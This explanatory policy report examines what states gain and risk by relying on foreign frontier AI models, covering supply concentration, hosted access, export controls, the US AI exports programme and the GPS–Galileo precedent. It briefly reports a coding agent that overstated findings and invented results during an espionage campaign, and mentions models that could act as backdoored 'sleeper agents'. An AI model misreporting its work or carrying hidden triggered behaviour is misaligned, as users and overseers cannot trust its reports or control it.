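# Shared frontier AI and national control: what states gain and risk by relying on foreign models

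## What frontier AI is, who supplies it, and what a state hands over when it uses it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence available at a given time. In 2026 that means large models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which draft text, analyse documents, write software and work through long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and most other governments use them as a service run from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the two countries "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states", though some depend more than others. For a dependent state, this arrangement is cheap and provides the best systems available, but it also puts part of the government's work on machines that a foreign company operates and a foreign government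 regulates.

### From question to answer

A model consists mostly of numbers. To set them, a developer has a program predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in response to the program's errors. Further rounds reward useful answers. The whole process is called training, and the resulting numbers are called the model's weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

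Inference means running a finished model to get answers. Suppose a health ministry official wants to know which of five bids for a hospital records system is riskiest. She types the question into a program on her computer and attaches the bids. The program adds standing instructions and sends everything over the internet to a data centre in another country. There the supplier's software cuts the text into short fragments, turns each fragment into numbers and passes them through the model's weights on racks of specialised chips. This calculation produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The official then sees four paragraphs and a recommendation on her screen.

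This is hosted access, in which a customer uses a model over a network while the supplier keeps the weights. The ministry gets its four paragraphs from a model and hardware that the supplier controls. The supplier ordinarily also has a readable copy of the bids, at least while the calculation runs, though a contract may limit how long it keeps them and who may look at them. It can also switch to a different version of the model at short notice without changing the interface. So the supplier, or a government with authority over it, can withdraw the service, observe it or change it.

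Woodward and Rogoyski connect the powers to withdraw an AI service and observe its use with work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and internet infrastructure, and showed that a state at the hub of an economic network can cut others off or monitor what passes through. The power to change the service matters more with AI than with these networks, because an AI model produces content itself, while a payment network carries messages that others have written.

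An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. If the health ministry downloads such a model and runs it on its own machines, the bids never leave the building and nobody abroad can switch that copy off. The ministry then has to buy the machines, find people to run them and accept the model's flaws. A government that hosts a system locally can still depend on foreign technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Chinese firms such as Zhipu AI market Chinese models to foreign governments together with hardware for the customer's own premises.

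### The layers of a service and who controls them

Answering the official's question involved several industries. CSET repeats a common description of AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The application is the program she used. A ministry can write one itself or hire a local firm to do it, so this is the easiest layer for a dependent state to own. The model belongs to its developer, who decides which version runs, who can use it and at what price, subject to the law of the developer's home country.

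Developers often own few computers themselves. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from such companies. A ministry that signs a contract with a model developer may therefore depend on a computing supplier it has never dealt with.

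The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. But one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so part of the control over supply lies outside the United States. Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

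Energy comes from the grid where the data centre is located, most often in the United States. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Energy is also the layer where some dependent states have something to offer. Kenya, for example, uses its geothermal power to attract data centres that it builds with foreign partners.

No state controls all five layers. The United States needs Taiwan's chip factories and foreign chipmaking equipment. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) index of government-backed projects, argues that a country that builds national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology, usually the chips.

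### How concentrated the supply is

CNAS is also the source of the figure most often quoted in this debate, that the United States and China together host 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The figure is based on data Epoch AI collected up to May 2025, in which the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent.

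The figure is less certain than it looks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which presented the dataset, estimated its coverage at 10 to 20 per cent of global AI supercomputer performance, though its authors thought the split between countries was broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Epoch AI has since published two other kinds of estimate. In October 2026 it used customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It has also estimated who owns the chips, wherever they are located.

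| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| AI computing power, by where the chips ended up | 72% | about 10% | since 2022, as of October 2026 |
| AI computing power, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |

On the newest count by location, the two countries have about 82 per cent between them. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Neither is trivial, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's total computing power. Even with a generous correction for these omissions, the United States has several times as much computing power as China.

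Woodward and Rogoyski write that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the same two countries, citing the CNAS index. The August 2026 edition of that index uses the more careful "virtually all". Such rankings change from week to week and depend on what they measure. Arena (2026), a public site where people vote on models' answers, had only Google, Anthropic and Meta models in its top fifteen on 22 November. Epoch AI's *Models*, which ranks by performance across benchmarks, had only OpenAI and Anthropic models in its top ten in September. Anthropic is the only company in both groups, and all the models in them are American.

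China is strongest in open-weight models, and its companies make nine of the ten highest-quality ones, according to CSET. Among the top models, a dependent state is therefore often choosing between a hosted American service and a Chinese model it can download.

### What a state hands over

Frontier AI differs from the many other things governments are content to import from two or three countries because it performs critical cognitive functions, meaning the analysis, judgement, planning and drafting on which a state's important decisions and its security rest. For example, an intelligence service decides which few of the day's intercepted messages an analyst will read, and a central bank judges whether one failing lender will bring down others. A cyber security agency ranks thousands of software flaws in order of repair, and a foreign ministry drafts its fallback position for a negotiation.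 A minister or senior official signs off on the result, but only after someone has settled which facts and options to include. If a foreign model did that part, the state has imported some of the decision.

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth compared AI to oil and nuclear technology, in which governments became primary actors fairly quickly, and expected the same to happen with AI. The comparison with oil fits the politics but not the product. A refinery can test a cargo of crude, and barrels of the same grade are interchangeable. Governments can also store oil, as the United States does in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which Hogarth put at 695 million barrels, but they cannot stockpile hosted access to a model. Military aircraft are a closer comparison because the buyer depends on the seller for spare parts and software for decades. Still, the buyer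 keeps the aircraft if relations sour, and an aircraft that cannot fly is easier to notice than a fault in a hosted model may be.

A hosted model can change after a state has bought access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski record that an American export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide, and that the more widely used one returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. That change was public, but a supplier can make smaller ones without telling anybody. A ministry that relies on the model for risk assessments might notice only that this month's assessments read a little differently.

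Faults can also stay hidden, because a wrong analysis may be as fluent as a right one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that in 2025 used Anthropic's coding agent to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The agent overstated its findings and invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. They could test a stolen password by trying to log in, but a state has no such test for an assessment of a neighbour's intentions, or learns the answer too late.

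States already buy advice from foreign consultancies, and small states rely on the intelligence services of larger allies. But officials can question a consultant, and over the years they learn how much to trust an ally's view. A consultant also advises one department at a time, whereas the same model may serve every department in a government, so a single fault or alteration would affect them all at once.

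### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to make and carry out its own decisions about the AI it relies on. It comes in degrees. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, a joint study from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) treat it as a spectrum of strategies and judge that almost no country can feasibly control every layer of the technology. CSET uses the term "partial sovereignty". Singapore, for example, has no cutting-edge AI chips of its own and draws on both American and Chinese technology, but it has built language models for Southeast Asia and works to keep control of its data, applications and rules.

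Other definitions make independence from foreign technology the goal in itself. The World Economic Forum's definition, which CSET quotes, starts from reducing reliance on foreign AI. But a government can reduce that reliance without becoming any better able to make decisions, for example by building a domestic model that is too weak for its officials to use.

Concern about national control of digital technology predates frontier AI. Governments took up "digital sovereignty" in the early 2010s, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American and British surveillance gave them a concrete reason to. As Woodward and Rogoyski note, the term has since broadened to cover anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local firms in procurement. Hogarth's essay of June 2018 applied the concern to machine learning. Hogarth predicted that rapid progress would drive governments to support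 national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. It would also separate the home countries of the leading AI companies from those that were "just a customer state". He thought the second group's economic dependence on the first would amount to a new kind of colonialism. Clifford highlighted the same idea in the newsletter *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, under the name "AI client states". Governments were already spending on AI by then, and Hogarth's essay lists some of the sums, including a French plan of March 2018 to invest €1.5 billion over four years. The surge in projects called "sovereign AI" is more recent. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted one government-backed sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026. Starting the count in 2023 exaggerates the growth, but half of the 184 projects date from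 the twelve months to June 2026.

### The trade-off and four answers to it

A dependent state gets the best available capability from the shared systems, for far less than a national effort would cost. In return it accepts that a foreign company and that company's government can withdraw, change or observe the service, and that its own experts usually cannot inspect the model. Governments and their advisers have four main answers:

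- Rely on the shared systems, because the benefits of the best models outweigh a risk that contracts, competition and the supplier's own interest in its customers can keep small.
- Build national models, because a state that cannot produce the capability itself holds it only for as long as somebody else permits.
- Use the foreign models for most work and keep a fallback model at home, one the state can run under its own control and that is good enough for essential functions if access ends.
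- Share control with other states, through negotiated promises of assured access or joint ownership of models and computers, so that no single government can decide alone.

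## The case for relying on the shared systems

The case for relying on foreign frontier models begins with cost. Developers pay for training upfront, and that cost is fixed, which means it is the same whether one ministry or a hundred governments use the model. Each extra customer requires chips and electricity for inference, but no further training. The more users share the training cost, the less each has to cover.

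### One model or ten

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer must spend $10 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier, and that answering one country's questions costs another $0.5 billion a year. If ten countries share one model, the total cost is $15 billion a year, or $1.5 billion each. If every country trains its own, the total is $105 billion, or $10.5 billion each, for ten models that do much the same work. In general, if training costs F and serving each country costs s, each of n countries sharing a model bears a cost of F/n + s, compared with F + s for a country that trains its own.

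Few governments would pay seven times as much. One with $1.5 billion to spend would need $0.5 billion to run the model, leaving $1 billion for training, a tenth of what went into the shared system. A national programme therefore usually means a weaker model for the same money. The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) similarly called a state-backed attempt to catch up "doomed", because OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion and it thought no effort that spent much less was credible.

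The advantage of sharing shrinks as use grows. If serving a country cost $5 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion, sharing would cost $6 billion and going alone $15 billion, which is two and a half times as much instead of seven. The example also assumes that the supplier charges only what the service costs. At the original level of use, a sole supplier could charge up to $10.5 billion, the cost of going alone, and keep the saving for itself.

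Who gets the saving therefore depends on competition. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that competition will stay intense and that profits will go to hardware makers and the organisations that use the models, rather than to model developers. If that is right, a state gives up little by leaving training to others. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht likewise warns governments against wasting resources on "a low-margin, winner-takes-all element of the AI stack". But "low-margin" and "winner-takes-all" are in tension, since a company that has taken the whole market can usually raise its margins. Silicon Continent wants middle-sized powers to guard against this by jointly paying for an open model slightly behind the frontier, which is already a step away from simply buying foreign models.

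### Going without as a loss of sovereignty

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that refusing the best foreign systems would undermine a state's independence. In the foreword to the institute's main paper on the subject, Blair calls the failure to obtain and use them "itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today". He reasons that countries without these tools will be less able to defend themselves, grow their economies or run public services, and so will come to depend on countries that have them. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on a definition of sovereignty as "agency and choice" rather than full control of the technology.

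This claim is most convincing in cyber security. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* describes Anthropic's Mythos models as especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. When the American government restricted them in June 2026, security leaders urged it to relent so that defenders would not lose their best tools. Owning a model gives a state little protection if its attackers have a better one. But a model a year behind the frontier may draft routine letters well enough, and it is hard to see how using one for that work would threaten sovereignty.

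Song and colleagues propose that governments choose one of three approaches for each layer of the technology, rather than rely on foreign providers for everything. A government can control a layer directly, steer it through regulation and purchasing, or depend on a foreign provider "at a fraction of the cost" of domestic development. They call a dependent government a "maker" if it negotiates joint development or technology transfer, as Brazil has done in its joint AI laboratories with China. It is a "taker" if it adopts a finished system that it can barely modify, audit or govern, as a ministry does when it simply buys hosted access.

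The paper acknowledges that foreign models are hard to inspect and could be "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. It recommends that governments keep "credible fallback options" for services such as national security and health care. Better terms also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, obtained American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

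### Which uses are worth paying to control

The economist Tera Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, thinks the debate exaggerates how helpless a buyer is. Countries import many things from a handful of suppliers, and Allas cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist in three-quarters of such concentrated trade. Even without another supplier, there are usually substitutes, and Allas describes four kinds:

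- **A near-equivalent product.** Madagascar grows about 80 per cent of the world's natural vanilla, but synthetic vanillin already provides most of the flavour people consume.
- **Another way of making the same thing.** Factories can produce titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, by two processes that can draw on different ores.
- **Older technology.** A traveller can use a paper street atlas, and a translator can use a dictionary instead of AI.
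- **Rebuilding the industry at home.** This can take years and cost a vast amount, but it is rarely impossible.

A government that lost its hosted model could switch to another company's model, run an open-weight model on its own machines, have officials do the work without AI, or train its own model. These options would not all help in the same emergency. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI protects a ministry against a decision by one company, but both are subject to American law, so a single order could cover both. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which some governments will not accept. Officials can take the work back only if they still know how to do it.

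Allas still sees value in control where substitutes exist. Allas treats sovereignty as insurance against events such as Washington withdrawing support for Britain's F-35 fighters, which would then slowly lose capability. How much insurance to buy depends on how likely the event is, how much damage it would do and what the cover costs. It then helps to ask which parts of the technology, and which uses of it, are worth paying to control.

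In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (2025), Wayan Vota, co-founder of the development technology site ICTworks, estimates that "maybe 10%" of applications need locally controlled systems, mainly in national security, military operations and the most sensitive government work. Vota considers global models superior for the other 90%, including medical diagnosis, farming and education, because their developers can spread research costs across the world. As evidence, Vota reports that the telemedicine platform Intelehealth halved the time to diagnosis in low- and middle-income countries using global models tuned to local conditions.

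The 10 per cent figure is a guess, and the Intelehealth result includes no comparison with a national model. Even so, most uses of AI in farming or schools probably don't need a state's own system. But Vota's exceptions include many of the critical cognitive functions for which dependence is most worrying, so the argument doesn't settle what a government should do about its intelligence service.

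### Waste, protectionism and state control

Vota also objects to sovereign AI on political grounds. Many governments have passed data localisation laws, which require companies to store data inside the country. Vota argues that these laws made cloud computing less efficient and disaster recovery harder, and that their real purposes were government control and economic protectionism. Vota expects the same from sovereign AI, with citizens getting a worse service so that the state or a local firm can own it.

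Kevin Frazier (2025) is more worried about who would control the technology. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, published by the online law and national security outlet Lawfare, Frazier defines "strong AI sovereignty" as a wholly domestic supply of data, computing power, talent and energy. Pursuing it concentrates AI development, because security rules steer the work towards institutions with clearances and the enormous capital costs favour firms close to the state. Money and researchers then go to military projects instead of health care or climate science. As countries arm themselves against each other's programmes, they cooperate less and create the rivalry they feared.

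This is a forecast, and Frazier does not measure how much civilian research sovereign projects have displaced. Some state-favoured projects, including one of Frazier's own examples, evidently add to what other countries can use. Frazier describes the French company Mistral as a national champion, but also lists it among the open-source projects whose future is threatened by sovereignty policies. Song and colleagues list Mistral's models, along with the Emirati model Falcon, among those that other countries can run and adapt.

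The charge that sovereign AI is wasteful has better support, if only because the companies selling it have a strong interest in promoting the idea. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* traces much of the idea's spread to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia sells most of the chips that such a policy requires. Tech Policy Press' *What sovereign AI budgets actually buy* says the word "sovereign" "justifies almost any purchase". Suppliers of hosted models have an equally clear interest in recommending the opposite, so a finance ministry should discount both sides' advice.

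### The American offer

The United States government has started promoting American companies' AI systems as a form of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an Asia-Pacific meeting in August 2025 that American export packages would bring buyers "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". Hodan Omaar (2025) quotes the speech with some surprise in *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*. In India in February 2026, Kratsios promised infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control", according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, in the newsletter consensusdrift.

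The United States promotes its AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs under Executive Order 14320. Companies form a consortium and assemble a package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. If Commerce approves the package, American officials offer it to foreign buyers as part of what the department calls a "menu". The consortium can also get diplomatic support, faster review of export licences and help obtaining federal finance. In an International Trade Administration announcement, William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce official, described the aim as global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

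Companies submitted 78 applications in the first round, which closed at the end of June 2026. On 16 November Commerce chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, as IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reported. The scheme is now called the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), a second route, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies assemble only the layers a particular foreign deal needs. Selection brings government support but not an export contract, so the list is not yet evidence of foreign demand.

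Large deals also happen outside the menu. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out an agreement that allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve sales that industry would have made anyway.

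What the buyer controls under these packages is mostly the top of the system. Pablo Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, calls it "deployment-layer" sovereignty. Chavez is a fellow at CNAS who has also held policy posts at Google and Microsoft. The partner decides how to configure the system and which rules govern its use, but American companies still supply or control the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure, even where a local firm operates the building. When Chavez wrote in February 2026, the White House had made no public commitment on several things that buyers ask for:

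- uninterrupted access that does not depend on export licences or changes of policy;
- a right to move to another system and keep operating if relations break down;
- a guarantee that data will stay in the country;
- freedom to combine the package with models from elsewhere, including China.

Keeping data in the country does not necessarily put it beyond the reach of American authorities. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law, they can compel a provider under United States jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, wherever it stores them. A customer that encrypts its data and holds the keys limits what the provider can produce, but the legal power remains. Chavez sees keeping the most sensitive work with a domestically controlled operator as the strongest protection. Chavez's CNAS colleagues Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri add that many countries want to define sovereignty for themselves, according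 to a summary in Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026).

Events in November 2026 bore out the criticism. In the same week that Commerce published its list of consortia, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file certain reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

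The same document formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world. The government never enforced that rule, but in under two years a buyer planning a ten-year system has seen Washington announce broad caps, drop them, promise sovereignty and impose new licence requirements on five countries.

### Whether the supplier's interests protect the customer

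A developer wants to keep its customers, but its government can override that interest, as the US government did with Anthropic in the June 2026 order. Supporters of reliance answer that governments also have something to lose.

Mutual dependence may give countries that rely on American models some protection against losing access. The Economist expects large customers to gain some protection because the developers need revenue to justify their investments and will lobby against restrictions that hurt foreign buyers. Some countries also make things the American industry cannot do without, such as Taiwan's chips, South Korea's memory and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Chavez sees a possible framework in Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains that treats its members as co-producers. If partners help to make the system, keeping it running becomes a shared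 problem, and Washington has less freedom to decide alone.

A cut-off would also damage the supplier's reputation. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that the main foreign reaction to the June order was alarm at an American "kill switch", which strengthened the case for sovereign AI. Every further withdrawal would push more customers towards Chinese models or their own, weakening the position the export programme is meant to build. The US government has since lifted the June controls. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called them "teething problems". The United States Studies Centre thought that too mild, but still advised Australia against building a frontier model.

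The reputational argument is sound but limited, since the prospect of damage to American exporters did not prevent the June order. That damage builds up over years, whereas officials who believe a model is dangerous may have to decide within days. Bargaining power is also very uneven. Few states have a company like ASML, and Guy Ward-Jackson, a contributor to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, writing as guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, considers even the existing chokepoints fragile when each country uses its own alone. A small state's subscriptions will barely affect a developer's revenue, and developers will lobby hardest for their largest markets.

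In *The Moonshot*, Leicht still regards mutual dependence as the best chance of keeping access, but concedes that it "won't work in every scenario". The Economist likewise advises countries to build enough data centres to switch to open-weight models if needed. Mutual dependence makes a long cut-off of a valued ally less likely, but it offers much less protection against a short cut-off, or to a state whose goodwill Washington does not need.

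## The case for building national models

Supporters of national models think a government should not let essential work depend on another government's self-interest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June 2026 order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. South Korea had reached a similar view a year earlier, when it announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI. According to the London research institute Chatham House, the country's lead strategist wants South Korea to control every essential part of its AI systems and escape the "neo-imperialism" of the rivalry between America and China. In *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Rohozinski argues that hosting or renting AI is not the same as owning or building it.

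The argument for national models applies even if the foreign supplier isn't hostile, because the supplier's government might one day want something different from what the customer wants and have the means to act on it.

### How a network becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that dependence in many important networks becomes more lopsided over time. The international relations theorists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had argued that dependence in global networks is largely mutual and that lopsided relationships tend to even out. The hope that a supplier's interests will protect its customers relies on much the same reasoning as Keohane and Nye's.

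A network is a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A newcomer usually gains most by connecting to a node that already has many ties, so the best-connected nodes attract still more and become hubs. Leaving a hub is then difficult, because a rival has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at about the same time.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s banks did this by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and First National City's American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so in 1973 they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions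 in more than 200 countries by 2016. The founders wanted to make payments cheaper and safer, but they also accidentally gave governments a way to control them.

A state with authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey.

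The power to monitor other countries through a network and the power to cut them off from it don't always come together. The United States could do both in financial messaging, provided its allies agreed, but on the internet it could only monitor. Under a programme called PRISM, American agencies could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, described such surveillance as "a home game for us". But the government had no comparable legal means to make those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

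Both effects apply to hosted AI. A few American companies control access to the technology for nearly everyone who wants to use it, and a government's questions and documents pass through their machines. The legal tools that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet in 2019 do exist for AI models, since the June order used export-control law to stop access to a running service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares the resulting power to China's hold on magnets and Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz.

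The comparison is weaker on lock-in. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry's risk assessment doesn't improve when another ministry uses the same model. AI companies become hubs mainly because training costs so much. Customers can switch between them fairly easily, but the new provider would still be within reach of American law.

Farrell and Newman expected states to respond by reducing their exposure. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from its supply chains, for example, Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. They thought the greatest threat to American power would come from allies in western Europe, which control important hubs or could credibly build alternatives. Those allies were already irritated. When Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, including penalties for foreign firms even if they had no presence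 in the United States, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

### The satellite navigation precedent

Europe has already built an expensive alternative to a free American service, the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS is a set of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its position. Until 2000 the Pentagon deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability, so that American forces would benefit from GPS more than anyone else. Lopez reported in the trade magazine *Flight International* that civilian users got an accuracy of about 100 metres under Selective Availability, and 10 metres or better once it ended.

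The US government had promised to stop degrading GPS signals by 2006, but Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that it would stop at midnight on 1 May 2000. According to Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, officials chose the earlier date partly because they feared that continuing would give other countries an incentive to build their own systems. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade signals, according to the official GPS website's page *Selective Availability*.

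However, Washington kept the more important power to deny access to the signal. Clinton also noted in his statement that the United States had shown it could "selectively deny GPS signals on a regional basis" when its security was under threat. European airlines got a better signal in May 2000, but their access to it still depended on an American decision.

Europe carried on with its own system, Galileo. In December 2001 President Jacques Chirac urged the European Union's members to avoid being reduced to a "vassal", as Agence Europe (2001) reported. Two months later the head of the European Space Agency, Antonio Rodotà, warned that America might deny Europe full use of GPS if it faced problems elsewhere in the world, according to Times Higher Education's *ESA Director-General warns Europe not to rely on GPS* (2002). The European Commission also argued, in CORDIS News' *No need for Galileo,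 says USA*, that a GPS monopoly might not provide future high-quality services free of charge.

American officials found this hard to believe. Lewis puts the likelihood of a cut-off for Europe at "nil" and describes a widespread suspicion that the real motive was commercial advantage or influence over American military activity. Galileo's planned frequencies were also in dispute because they overlapped with those of a new GPS military signal, so the United States might have been unable to jam Galileo in a war without jamming its own signal. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to his counterparts in all fifteen EU countries to object. The Commission called the intervention "unjustified" in a note in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*.

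By 2003 the United States had accepted that it could not stop Galileo. In the settlement that followed, Europe protected the American military signal, and the United States agreed to adopt Europe's civilian signal structure for future GPS satellites. So Europe gained from Galileo long before the system worked. The prospect of a rival system helped end the degradation of the civilian GPS signal, and Europe's determination to build one gave it a say in the international standard. Supporters of national AI models can reasonably hope for something similar, since a customer with a credible alternative gets better terms even without using that alternative.

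Galileo was expensive and slow to build. France's Court of Auditors put its cost at $11 billion. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that Galileo and a smaller European navigation programme together cost more than $14 billion from 1994 to 2020, against an original budget of $5 billion. EU governments approved Galileo in 1999 and had spent only half the money by the end of 2013.

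Countries that trusted Washington less had stronger reasons to build their own systems. Russia revived its Soviet-era system, GLONASS. Andrews, in a magazine article for a Beijing business school, traces China's decision to an alleged incident in 1996, when China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan, lost contact with two, and came to believe that America had cut the GPS signal. China decided that year to build its own system, BeiDou, within 25 years. It launched the last satellite in June 2020, and Bloomberg's *China Threatens U.S. Space Power by Completing Satellite Network* gives an estimated cost of more than $10 billion for the system.

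### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The political part of the comparison holds. One state controlled something that others relied on, its promises were never completely credible, and even close allies paid to reduce their dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even less credible, because private firms own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

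Hosted AI gives a state a reason to build its own system that GPS did not. Satellite navigation is a one-way broadcast, and Yicai Global's *Beidou* points out that a receiver therefore gives nothing away by using it. The provider could cut off access to GPS but could not use the signal to monitor users. A hosted model receives each question and any attached documents, so its provider can monitor users as well as cut them off.

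The comparison is weakest on how long the investment lasts. A satellite system needs maintenance and replacement satellites (Lewis puts the running cost of GPS in 2004 at about $750 million a year), but a position accurate to a few metres is as useful ten years later as on the first day. An AI model starts to fall behind as soon as its developer finishes it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a state that paid for one run would have to spend nearly fourteen times as much to match the frontier three years later. Galileo could be several years late and still be useful, but a national model delayed that long would be obsolete before anyone used it.

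Receivers can also combine signals from several satellite systems, so Europeans did not have to give up GPS when they gained Galileo. A government can likewise use a national model alongside foreign ones, but the weaker model does not make the stronger one more accurate. Galileo is good evidence that allies will pay for independence, but much weaker evidence that a one-time investment in AI would keep them independent.

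### Whom the law can compel

A government can give orders to a company whose staff, offices and computers are on its territory. In an emergency it could require a domestic developer to keep serving hospitals, deposit a copy of its weights with a public body or let inspectors into its data centre. A foreign developer may be unable to help even if it wants to. When the June order took effect, customers in allied countries usually had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying its own country's law.

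Foreign governments can use their power over their own companies to obtain data, as the United States can under the CLOUD Act. China requires companies that store data there to give the state access. Chatham House reports that the American law worries even close allies. In November 2025, a Canadian government white paper warned that foreign legal claims over data stored in Canada put Canada's data sovereignty at risk.

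A state with a large market can also impose conditions on foreign developers, and Farrell and Newman note that the EU has done this effectively on privacy. But fining a foreign firm does not restore a service that another government has forbidden, or give the state access to weights stored abroad. Power over domestic firms is therefore most valuable in the emergency that supporters of national models fear.

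A state can lose control of a domestic developer if a foreign company buys it. DeepMind began in London, but Alphabet owns it and its most capable models are American products. A state that wants a developer it can compel may therefore have to block foreign takeovers as well as pay for training. Citizens might not welcome that power, since the government could order the developer to suppress criticism as well as to keep hospitals running. Chatham House warns that governments can use sovereign AI for automated repression and surveillance.

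### Values and language

Developers decide which texts a model learns from, which answers earn a reward in training and which requests it should refuse. For most of the world, people in another country make those choices. Several governments have responded by supporting models of their own. Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open model with 70 billion weights, and its training data covered more than 1,000 languages. The EU has OpenEuroLLM, Singapore leads the SEA-LION project for Southeast Asia, and Indonesia has Sahabat-AI, which its developers describe as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians".

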